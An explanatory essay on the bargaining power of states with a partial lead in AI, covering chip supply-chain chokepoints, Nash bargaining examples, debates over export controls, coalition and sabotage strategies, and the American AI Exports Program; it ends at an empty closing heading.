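# Bargaining power of states with a partial lead in AI

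## What a partial lead in AI is and how it gives bargaining power

A state has a partial lead in artificial intelligence (AI) when it is ahead of its rivals by a margin they can narrow and still depends on other states for inputs or compliance. The United States is the main example today. American companies build the most capable models, but Taiwanese factories make most of the chips that run them, and a single Dutch company makes the most advanced machines in those factories. A state in this position and the states it depends on all have something to offer or withhold when they negotiate over trade, security or AI safety.

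A partial lead in AI covers the wide range between monopoly and parity. A state with a monopoly would control everything that goes into a frontier model (one of the most capable models in existence at a given time). No rival could build one without its permission, so it could set its terms and wait for others to accept them. Under parity, rivals have models of similar quality and similar access to supplies, so none has anything in AI to trade that the others lack. Where a state sits between these extremes affects which agreements it will sign. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on the terms of a possible treaty, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and adds that states' incentives to join may depend sensitively on that gap.

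A leader's dependence on others matters at least as much as the size of its lead, because that dependence is why it has to bargain at all. Public discussion tends to focus on the size of the lead.

### The layers of AI and who holds them

AI depends on a physical supply chain that starts with minerals. Chips need gallium, a metal that refiners recover as a by-product of making alumina, and data centres' power systems need copper, rare earths, graphite and cobalt. Chipmakers also need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Companies design accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI's arithmetic, and fabrication plants make them. High-bandwidth memory feeds data to each accelerator, and a packaging step joins the two into a working part. Data centres house the finished chips and supply compute, the processing power that developers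 use to train and run models, which are the last link in the chain.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper on supply-chain concentration, puts most of these layers on one scale. The shares below come from it.

| Layer | Leading holder | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | China | 99% of gallium, 93% of graphite processing, 90% of rare-earth processing |
| Chipmaking equipment (EUV) | ASML, Netherlands | 100% |
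| Design of AI accelerators | Nvidia, United States | 86% |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan | 92% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, United States | 100% between them |
| Data centres (cloud services) | Three American companies | 63% between them |
| Frontier models | American and Chinese organisations | about 90% of 2025 releases |

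The figure for Taiwanese fabrication comes from 2021 research, and newer plants elsewhere may have lowered it since. But no plausible correction would put one state ahead at every stage. The United States is strong in chip design, cloud services and models, and has one of the three memory makers, but it has no maker of EUV machines. China builds frontier models and refines most of the minerals, while its chip industry has struggled at the leading edge. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each lead a stage that both the United States and China need, and build few frontier models themselves.

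Electricity is also part of the chain, though market shares measure it poorly. According to Akimitsu, a new American power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid. That delay is an opening for countries with spare electricity. After dozens of interviews with companies, officials and analysts, Winter-Levy (2024) observed in *The AI Export Dilemma* that the Gulf states bring both energy and capital to the negotiations.

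Akimitsu compared the layers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each supplier's market share, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000. A lone supplier scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud services score 1,410, memory 4,174, packaging 8,100, gallium 9,804 and EUV machines 10,000, so concentration rises from the models back toward the raw materials. Models score only about 500 when counted by developer, but more than 5,500 when counted by country, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

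A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain with so few suppliers that one of them can block everyone else's access. Its holder's power comes mainly from the threat to stop supply, since raising the price may have little effect. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, for example, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by only a tenth of one percent, but no one could make the chip without it.

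Most of the mineral chokepoints are also man-made. China has 1.3 percent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the world's supply. It has about a third of the graphite reserves but does 93 percent of the processing. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc operations could yield five times today's gallium output if their owners installed the equipment to recover it. They mostly haven't, for commercial reasons. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. A government willing to pay for unprofitable capacity could reverse this over some years, so rivals can wear down control of a layer just as they can wear down a lead in models.

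### Outside options and how a deal splits

A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail. For a country that wants American chips, the outside option is whatever it can build at home or buy elsewhere. For the United States, it is the value of selling to other customers or of pressing ahead in AI alone. Leverage is the ability to change another party's outside option, or its expected gain from a deal, so that it concedes more.

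In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed how to derive one definite outcome from a few general assumptions about two people who both stand to gain from a deal. Write V for the total value of the agreement, *d* for each side's outside option and *x* for what each side receives. Nash's solution is the division that makes this product as large as possible:

(*x* of leader − *d* of leader) × (*x* of follower − *d* of follower)

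When the sides are dividing a fixed total and bargain with equal skill, the product peaks where their two gains are equal. Each side therefore gets its outside option plus half of whatever the agreement adds:

leader's share = leader's outside option + ½ × (total value − both outside options)

Suppose an agreement is worth 100 in total, and the outside options are worth 40 to the leader and 10 to the follower. The agreement adds 50 to what the two would have without it. They split that gain equally, 25 each, so the leader ends with 65 and the follower with 35.

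If the follower finds a workaround, such as a domestic chip or a different supplier, that raises its outside option to 30, the deal adds only 30, each side takes 15, and the split moves to 55/45. If the follower has no workaround but can retaliate, for example by cutting off minerals, and this lowers the leader's outside option from 40 to 20, the deal adds 70, each side takes 35, and the split is again 55/45.

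| Case | Leader's option | Follower's option | Value the deal adds | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65/35 |
| Follower finds a workaround | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55/45 |
| Follower can retaliate | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55/45 |
| Both fear the race itself | 30 | 0 | 70 | 65/35 |

The two middle rows have the same split because the leader's share is half of (total + leader's option − follower's option). Only the difference between the outside options counts, and each point of difference moves half a point of the deal to the side with the better option. But the two situations differ in how much each side loses if talks fail. After a workaround each loses 15, which the follower can tolerate, while under threat of retaliation each loses 35, which gives both good reason to keep talking.

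The same arithmetic explains why a partial lead rarely lets a state dictate terms. Even if the leader could push the follower's outside option down to zero, it would get only 70 of the 100. To take everything, it would need an outside option worth as much as the agreement itself, and then it would have no reason to sign. Past a certain point, a bigger lead makes agreement impossible. With outside options of 95 and 10, the two sides already have more in total than the 100 the agreement offers, so no split could benefit both.

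How close the leader is to that point depends partly on how dangerous it thinks unrestrained competition would be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using features built into chips to enforce agreements, models the choice to join an AI treaty. In the model, a state stays out if its chance of winning the race is high, the prize is large and the risk of catastrophe is low. But even a state with an 80 percent chance of winning may do better inside the treaty, given values for the prize and the risk that the paper treats as plausible. The result depends on those values, and governments disagree about them. In the last row of the table, a danger that takes 10 from each side's outside option leaves the split unchanged and makes the agreement worth 20 more. The paper notes that if the leader still refuses equal terms, the laggard can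 offer concessions to bring it in.

"Equal skill" is a strong assumption. In later versions of the theory, impatience matters as well as need, and the side that needs the deal less may be in more of a hurry. A leader whose margin is shrinking could be in that position. If haste meant that it captured only 40 percent of the added value in the starting case, it would get 60 instead of 65. These numbers are only illustrative, since no government can put a figure on the value of an AI agreement. The formula also leaves out the coalitions that can form when three or more parties bargain.

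### From trade dependence to chokepoints

The arithmetic takes outside options as given, but the economist Albert Hirschman asked where they come from. His *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) starts from the fact that a break in trade hurts the more dependent partner more. A large state can therefore gain power by steering its trade toward smaller countries that would struggle to replace that trade, as Germany did in Eastern Europe in the 1930s. Hirschman thought that even ordinary trade between large and small countries creates this potential for power, whether or not anyone intends it.

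He also described the supply effect: a state can use trade to stockpile resources and shift its dealings toward reliable partners, which leaves it less exposed to pressure. A commentary on interest.co.nz describes today's stockpiling of rare earths and the push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors as examples of this effect. Making others dependent lowers their outside options, while the supply effect raises the state's own, and equal changes in either add equally to its bargaining power.

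The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang built a framework for estimating how much influence a country could gain by threatening to disrupt trade. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reported their main finding that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. The estimate covers what a country could threaten, not what it would actually get. It is still a reason not to infer a country's leverage from the rank of its economy or its AI models.

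*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) raised a serious objection to Hirschman's inference, using bargaining theory to argue that lopsided dependence does not by itself give the stronger party political influence. Suppose the leader and the follower have bargained over chip sales and settled on a 65/35 split. The price already reflects the leader's advantage, so if the leader now demands a political commitment as well, the follower can ask for something in return. Say the commitment is worth 10 to the leader and would cost the follower 4. A price cut of 7 in exchange would leave each of them 3 better off, so they can make a deal. If the commitment would cost the follower 12, no price cut could benefit both sides, however dependent the follower is.

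The article concludes that a large state that already gets the best possible terms from its trade cannot also get political influence from it. But it acknowledges that when buyers face an interruption in supply, as they have with oil, a government may value the good far more than the market does, and the supplier's bargaining power may then exceed its market power. AI chips could well be such a good. A leader can therefore still have leverage under this objection, but to win political concessions it has to offer buyers better terms than it otherwise would, or give up sales.

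Whereas Hirschman's argument concerned pairs of trading partners, *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines networks. Businesses looking for efficiency tend to cluster around a few hubs, since a service that everyone else uses is cheaper and more useful, and latecomers join where the others already are. A government with authority over a hub can use it as a tool of statecraft, even though nobody designed it for that purpose. The government can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others."

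Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit a hub only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that jurisdiction. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange payments, has its headquarters near Brussels and by 2016 served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States and its allies could monitor SWIFT and exclude others from it, so long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information without asking anyone's permission, but Farrell and Newman judge that it lacked the domestic institutions to exclude other states from the network.

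The chip supply chain looks more like SWIFT. Its hubs lie under Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and American law, so Washington needs other governments to close it off completely. Winter-Levy likewise argued that strategies of restriction rely on the United States and its allies together dominating key parts of the chain, and called that dominance a contingent feature of the moment. But Washington can use access to American models as a chokepoint without any ally's consent, because American law alone covers the companies that run them. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government required one leading developer to get a licence before offering its most advanced models to any foreign person.

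Frontier models may not be a chokepoint. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, gives three tests for one. One country, or a group of close allies, must have a near monopoly; buyers must have no substitute in the short term; and the holder must be able to inflict much more pain than it suffers. "Mere leadership" is not enough. The United States is the world's largest importer, but it takes only about 13 percent of world imports, so a country that lost the American market could still sell elsewhere. Even a dominant supplier can lose its leverage if buyers find substitutes. In January 2020 China supplied about three-quarters of America's imported-mask needs, but within a year of the Covid-19 outbreak American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Rare earths are much harder to replace because a typical mining project takes nine years to reach production.

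By these tests, Nvidia's accelerators are a chokepoint for now, with more than 85 percent of the market. American models are probably not a chokepoint. They are better than the alternatives, but a country that loses access to them can switch to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough compute can run them. The best open-weight models come from China. A government that cuts off access to its country's models therefore lowers the other side's outside option by the difference in quality, which may be large for some uses and trivial for others.

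### What makes a threat to withhold credible

A chokepoint gives a state bargaining power only if others believe the state will use it. The most obvious reason to doubt this is the cost to the state itself. China earned roughly $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman compares this with an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that a 30 percent disruption in one element, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. That estimate is a projection, but even if it were ten times too high, the American loss would still be many times China's export earnings. China can afford to carry out that threat. By contrast, tariffs on Canada are expensive for the United States, even though Canada depends heavily on the American market, which takes more than three-quarters of its exports. One economist estimated that a 25 percent tariff would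 cost each American household about $700. Washington exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the effective rate was 3.1 percent.

A threat also has to let the target avoid the harm by conceding. Fishman separates measures meant to change a government's behaviour from those meant to weaken the government, and puts American chip controls on China under both the Biden and Trump administrations in the second group. A control that will stay in place whatever the target does gives the target no reason to concede now, though it may still affect later bargaining by slowing the target down.

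The target must believe, too, that the way out is real. A government weighing a demand will compare what happens if it refuses with what happens if it gives in, and it should concede only when

cost of conceding < (chance of a cut-off if it refuses − chance of a cut-off if it complies) × harm from a cut-off

Suppose a cut-off would do the target 30 units of harm, and refusing a demand brings an 80 percent chance of one. If complying lowers that chance to 10 percent, the target should be willing to give up as much as 21 units. If it thinks the chance would still be 60 percent, it should give up no more than 6. The supplier's chokepoint is equally strong in both cases, but it has much less leverage in the second. Woodward and Rogoyski's account of the June 2026 order matters for bargaining because allied users lost access without warning, so good behaviour had not protected them. The difficulty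 of making a promise believable when the promiser will later gain by breaking it is called the commitment problem, and it affects a leader's promises of supply as much as its promises of restraint.

Using a threat also weakens it. Fishman argues that targets start adapting as soon as a restriction begins, and so do others who fear they are next. After the West sanctioned Russia in 2014, China launched its own payment system in 2015, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. It is far smaller than SWIFT, but an alternative improves a country's outside option even if the country never uses it, provided it could switch in a crisis. Farrell and Newman put more weight on how well hubs resist challengers in the short and medium term. Both views can be right if a hub keeps most of its traffic while its owner's threats to restrict access slowly lose force.

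This leaves a leader with a choice about when to cut off supplies, because it can't fully use the same chips both to deter a rival and to weaken it. If the aim is to deter some future act, Fishman reasons, the leader should let the rival grow more dependent and hold the cut-off in reserve. If the aim is to weaken the rival, the leader should cut supplies now.

### Four views on using a lead

Much of the disagreement over AI diplomacy is about that choice. Winter-Levy sorted American opinion in late 2024 into strategies of control, diffusion and leverage, while conceding that the groupings were crude. There are four main views once we include people who want an early treaty and the countries negotiating with the United States.

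Supporters of denial, which means withholding technology to slow a rival, want the leading state to widen its lead first and negotiate later, when it would have less to lose if talks failed. Supporters of supply want it to sell chips and models abroad, freely or in return for stated commitments, so that other countries build on its technology and have more to lose by abandoning it. Supporters of an early agreement want it to negotiate before its lead shrinks, because it will win fewer concessions afterward. Many people in states without the lead argue that those states have more leverage than one would infer from a ranking of AI models, since the leading state needs their factories, minerals, electricity, markets or consent.

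## The case for widening the lead before negotiating

Chris McGuire made the fullest recent case for denial before negotiation in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He wrote it for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. He had led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council and, before that, worked on arms control with Russia.

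McGuire accepts that the United States and China share some dangers. A terrorist who used an AI model to build a biological weapon could kill Americans and Chinese alike, and in the long run only cooperation can deal with that threat. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind. He estimates that China trails by eight months, a gap small enough for its leaders to believe they can catch up, and serious limits on AI would make that harder. So he expects China to refuse such limits, or to accept them and cheat, as long as it thinks it can close the gap and does not fear reprisal.

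A follower might hold out because it expects better terms later. Suppose a deal today would split 100 units 65/35 in favour of the United States, and China expects to catch up in a few years, when a deal would split them 50/50. Unless China would lose a lot in the intervening years, it does better by waiting. McGuire wants to change China's expectation that it will catch up.

### Three ways to change China's mind

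He sees three ways to do it. Washington could loosen its export controls, let China catch up, and hope it then keeps its word. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change minds in Beijing. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", which means tightening the controls until the American lead is much wider, and only then negotiating.

He rejects loosening the controls because it would make American security depend on Chinese goodwill. He points out that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. At the only previous US-China talks on AI, in 2024, Chinese diplomats mostly complained about chip controls. He also rejects waiting, because it means depending on a catastrophe.

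The remaining option is maximum pressure. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. Chinese developers make up some of the shortfall with American chips that they buy legally, rent through cloud services or smuggle through third countries, and with chips made on American equipment. If Washington closed those routes, he argues, it could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. Analysts disagree about how much the controls have widened the gap so far. McGuire also estimates that AI capability doubles every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead is two doublings, or a factor of four, and a 24-month lead is six doublings, or a factor of 64. Capability has no agreed unit, so these factors are only a rough guide, but they show why he calls such a lead "an eternity in AI development."

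In the meantime he would allow a dialogue with China on safety that excluded export controls. Chung's *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* gives a reason to exclude them. When Washington treats controls as negotiable, allies have less incentive to cooperate, and companies keep up their Chinese business in the hope that the controls will be eased. His example is a deal in which the Trump administration suspended its restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year, and China suspended its controls on rare earths.

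But if the United States will never trade away the controls, China can't get them lifted by conceding, which was Fishman's point about measures meant to weaken a rival. In McGuire's plan, the controls are intended to make China want an agreement, and the United States has to offer something else in exchange, which he proposes should be limits on American AI.

It is also hard to say when the lead would be big enough. A commentary in Townhall (2026), published during the Beijing summit, agreed with McGuire that negotiating requires leverage, but held that the United States already had it. McGuire thought the United States needed another ten months or more of lead.

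### The missile crisis as evidence

McGuire's main historical evidence is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. He writes that their nuclear talks had produced nothing of substance before then. By the summer of 1963 they had signed a hotline agreement and a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. *Confronting Another Axis* (2024), a historical essay, also dates the easing of the Soviet stance in Europe to November 1962. China's leaders never had such a scare, which McGuire thinks is partly why they distrust arms control.

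The timing of the 1963 treaty fits, although test-ban talks had begun in 1958, and both powers had stopped testing for almost three years before the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. More importantly, the crisis doesn't obviously support maximum pressure. The United States already had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and that lead had not produced a treaty. The crisis added the fear of a war that both sides would lose. It is therefore better evidence for waiting for a shock, which McGuire rejects, than for widening a lead. He could reply that a wide enough gap in AI would frighten China without a disaster. But both sides were frightened in 1962, whereas under maximum pressure China would feel most of the fear.

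In 1963, China had no nuclear weapons. It denounced the test-ban treaty as an attempt by the nuclear powers to preserve their monopoly, and it exploded its first bomb in October 1964. This supports McGuire's premise that a state will refuse limits while it believes it can catch up. But it also suggests that a state can keep believing this when it is very far behind, so widening the lead may not persuade it to accept limits.

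### A lead held by a coalition

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, proposed a version of this strategy for a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente strategy". The coalition would secure the AI supply chain, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its aims. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. As more countries joined the coalition, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the contest and taking the benefits.

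A coalition would also be able to close off the chip supply chain, which the United States cannot do alone. Under the terms Amodei set out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), members would share chips and equipment freely, deny them to adversaries, help defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Like-minded democracies would join first, and other countries could follow once they met the standards. Chung wants a similar body modelled on CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc.

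PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to world leaders at the 2026 G7 summit. A source familiar with the matter told CNBC that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said trade in chips should exclude China. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from such a policy.

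The entente depends on allies believing that they will get their share, and they soon had reason to doubt it. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) notes that Washington's June 2026 order restricting foreign access came the day after Amodei published his membership terms and covered two of Anthropic's own models.

### Whether a wider gap leads to a signature, a race or sabotage

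Widening the gap gets the leader better terms, but it does not necessarily make the follower more willing to sign. In the earlier example, with outside options of 40 and 10, each side gained 25 from a deal. If tighter controls move the options to 60 and 0, the leader's share rises from 65 to 80, but the deal adds only 40 in total, so the follower gains 20 by signing rather than 25. Now suppose the leader's option stays at 60 but the follower fears the leader's AI so much that its own option falls to −30. The deal then adds 70, and the follower gains 35. A wider gap increases the follower's gain from signing only if it hurts the follower's outside option more than it helps the leader's. McGuire's argument therefore depends on Beijing seeing American AI as a grave threat to its security, as he says himself.

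A frightened state could also race harder. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark objects that if the West pursues an entente, China is virtually certain to do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race. He argues that developers are closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it, so both sides lose if either builds it.

How much this counts against the entente depends partly on whether China could go any faster. In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies should lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an analysis in which Huawei makes 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If chips are what hold China back, trying harder may not speed it up much. Anthropic also argues that a comfortable lead makes caution easier, because when rivals are close,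 companies feel pressure to release models without enough testing and governments hesitate to regulate. That is plausible for the leader, but the follower might still skip safety work to save time and scarce chips.

The follower's other choice is to attack the leader's projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would respond to any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Rivals have reason to fear that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to overpower everyone else or might lose control of it. AI projects are also fairly easy to damage, so rivals can threaten to stop the leader before it builds superintelligence, and a leader that takes the threat seriously will hold back. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the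 nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation ladder that begins with cyberattacks and corrupting models and, in extreme cases, reaches destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The precedents it cites include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. These show that states do sabotage programmes they fear, but they are weaker evidence of what China would do. The saboteurs were either much stronger than their target or already at war with it, while China would be attacking a nuclear power that was ahead of it in AI.

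If the threat is credible, it can cancel what the leader gained by widening the gap. Suppose controls have moved the leader's outside option to 60 and the follower's to 0, giving an 80/20 split, and the follower can then do enough damage to cut the leader's option to 30. The split goes back to 65/35, and the leader has borne the cost of the controls without increasing its share.

Critics doubt that mutual sabotage would be stable. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favours halting frontier development, points out that the strategy assumes rivals can see dangerous progress coming and stop it in time. Satellites can find a data centre but may not detect a better training method. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that sabotage could escalate into military conflict. If developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and covert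 sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missile strikes, which would make the standoff very unstable. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would be inclined to sabotage a threatening project anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into a system of deterrence.

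The critics may well be right about stability, but maximum pressure would still be dangerous if sabotage looked better to Beijing than falling permanently behind. The temptation would probably be strongest while the gap was opening, when China could still do serious damage but expected to lose the ability soon. A lead of 18 months in models that fell well short of superintelligence might not provoke an attack. The largest gap in McGuire's argument is that he does not discuss sabotage as a response to his plan.

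### Why a leader far ahead would accept limits

If the plan worked, the United States would need an agreement less than it does now, but McGuire argues that it would not have to concede much to get one. On this view, a China that felt threatened by American AI would see even "modest constraints" on that AI as in its own interest, and would have too little leverage to hold out for more. This is sound bargaining theory, provided the limits hurt the leader much less than they help the follower. McGuire doesn't name any such limits, so it is hard to judge whether they exist.

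A leading state might also want to slow down for its own benefit. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. A government that already planned to slow down could promise China that it would, giving up little more by doing so. But it would have to make its own companies slow down, and Amodei concedes that American policymakers have largely rejected even measures he considers common sense, because there is so much money in AI.

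McGuire wants China to see a gap that is wide and "rapidly expanding". But if the gap is expanding, the United States can expect better terms next year than this year, so it has the same reason to delay signing that China has today.

Both sides would then have to keep their promises. McGuire says that no one could verify an agreement now, but that China would comply later for fear that superior American models would catch it cheating. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* explains that cheating would be hard to detect, because an AI research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it, whereas inspectors could measure the tonnage limited by the naval treaties of the 1920s. Better models might help with detection, but that depends on future technology. China also has a record of poor compliance with a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, as CNAS (2026) acknowledges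 even though it favours talking to Beijing.

McGuire gives no matching reason for the United States to comply. A China with little leverage could not punish an American breach, so the imbalance that allowed Washington to get good terms would also make its promises harder to believe. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, under which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their missile defences and so stayed vulnerable to each other. A similar bargain over AI would leave China able to retaliate if the United States cheated, but the United States would have to give up much of the security that a wider lead was supposed to provide.

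Some agreements may not require a lead. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that McGuire treats a dialogue about reducing risks as if it were an arms-control negotiation, in which each side must accept limits on its models. In 2024 the two governments agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to slow its AI development. McGuire welcomes that agreement but thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military case in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI.

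## The case for supplying other countries, freely or on conditions

McGuire's plan covers what to refuse China. Most countries that want American chips and models are not rivals of the United States, so Washington also has to decide what to sell them and on what terms. Winter-Levy divides American opinion on this into three strategies. Under control, the United States would keep the most advanced chips and models within a small group of close allies. Under diffusion, it would sell its technology quickly and widely so that other countries build on it. Under leverage, it would supply each country only in return for concessions.

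His interviews suggested that the choice between control and diffusion depends a good deal on how fast people expect AI to advance. Someone who thinks enormous breakthroughs are a few years away will want to delay rivals even briefly. Someone who thinks AI will spread through economies over decades, as electricity did, will care less about who has the best model this year than about whose technology most of the world will use. Companies with something to sell mostly opposed controls too, with chipmakers resisting limits on hardware and Meta resisting limits on models. Winter-Levy called some of this self-serving, though the argument about adoption doesn't depend on who profits from it.

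### How sales create dependence

A country that buys Nvidia's accelerators usually writes and tunes its software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to a Huawei chip means rewriting some of that code and retesting all of it. A government that signs a long cloud contract puts its data and applications with one provider, and leaving means moving the data, retraining staff and risking breakdowns. Technical standards tie a country to its supplier more slowly. If a country's hospitals and power grid follow American security rules, any later supplier has to meet those rules or persuade the country to replace them. One advocate argued in the Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* that the choice of vendor becomes nearly impossible to reverse once the infrastructure is in place. That is probably too strong, but the seller gains even if switching is only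 expensive.

In the earlier case, the follower had a workaround worth 30, and the deal split 55/45 in the leader's favor. Here the leader is the United States and the workaround is a Chinese system. After five years on American technology, switching would cost the buyer 12, which reduces the value of the workaround to 18. The next deal therefore splits 61/39, and the United States gains 6, half of the switching cost.

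A buyer that expects to lose 6 later should ask for a discount worth about 6 at the start. Dependence then gives the seller a lasting profit only if buyers underestimate it. The seller's government might still accept the bargain, because a political concession in five years may matter far more to it than a lower price today matters to its companies.

Supporters of diffusion also worry that China will sell to other countries if the United States doesn't. Running a finished model can require less advanced chips than training one, so China might soon offer local data centres that are good enough. Saudi Arabia, which faced American limits on chips, expanded joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and put $400 million into the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. But if McGuire is right about how little AI computing power China produces, China has few chips to export and is still a weak alternative for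 hardware. It is a much better alternative for models, since buyers can run Chinese open-weight models on American chips.

### The American AI exports programme

The Trump administration would rather sell the chips and the models together. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, and the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) set out the terms the following spring. A group of companies must offer a "full stack" of five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. Normally at least 51 percent of the hardware's value should be American, and American owners should hold at least 51 percent of any closed model. The rules exclude models from "countries of concern", a legal category that includes China, even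 if the weights are public. As an exception, a foreign company may supply the main hardware or the models in a package for its own country.

American diplomats then present the approved packages for foreign governments and companies to choose from. A buyer may get faster review of the export licences it needs and a referral for federal financing, such as loans, guarantees or political risk insurance. The programme doesn't guarantee any of this, or the licences themselves, so a country could choose a package and still not get the chips.

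Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). By then the government had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, SI being short for "Super Intelligence". On 30 November it began taking applications for single deals that don't include the full stack.

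It is too early to tell whether the programme will win customers that American companies would not have won anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) mainly worry that it won't, and *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* argues that the government should run it as economic statecraft. Applicants choose their own target markets, and companies prefer countries that can pay. CNAS (2025) had recommended concentrating on "swing markets", where private companies invest less than American strategic interests would justify. *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* notes that Chinese firms arrive in poorer countries with state-backed finance and years of diplomatic contact. If the aim of spreading American AI is to keep such countries from depending on China, selling to rich customers who already prefer Nvidia does little to achieve it.

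Buyers may also want something that isn't on offer. Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026) summarises an argument by Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri that many countries want to define AI sovereignty for themselves and have little interest in Washington's definition. The exception for foreign companies partly meets this demand, but the American government decides when to grant it.

### What a seller can ask for in return

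Winter-Levy's third strategy is to trade access for concessions. Some of its supporters would ask only for measures connected with AI, such as guarding data centres against spies and hackers, reporting AI incidents, checking the identity of large computing customers, keeping a register of advanced chips or setting up a safety institute. Others would ask for much more, such as distance from Huawei, military basing rights, votes at the United Nations or better terms of trade.

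These requests have very different effects on later bargaining. Security rules cost money but also protect the buyer's investment, so a buyer should need little in return for accepting them. Investing in the United States may be a small concession for a Gulf wealth fund if it wanted American AI assets anyway. Giving up Chinese equipment is a more serious concession, because it removes the buyer's alternative supplier. In the numerical example, a buyer whose outside option falls from 30 to 10 loses 10 points in the next deal, and it should ask for compensation for that loss in the current deal.

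Negotiating country by country is also slow and can cause offence. Washington gives away a strategic technology for minor favours if it asks too little, and may lose the customer if it asks too much. One industry source warned Winter-Levy that chip quotas for each country would become a "trustometer", a public ranking of how far the United States trusted each one. The Biden administration nonetheless issued a rule in January 2025 that sorted the world into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). No administration enforced it. The Trump administration announced its repeal that May and negotiated deals with individual governments instead.

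### Two proposals for a wider bargain

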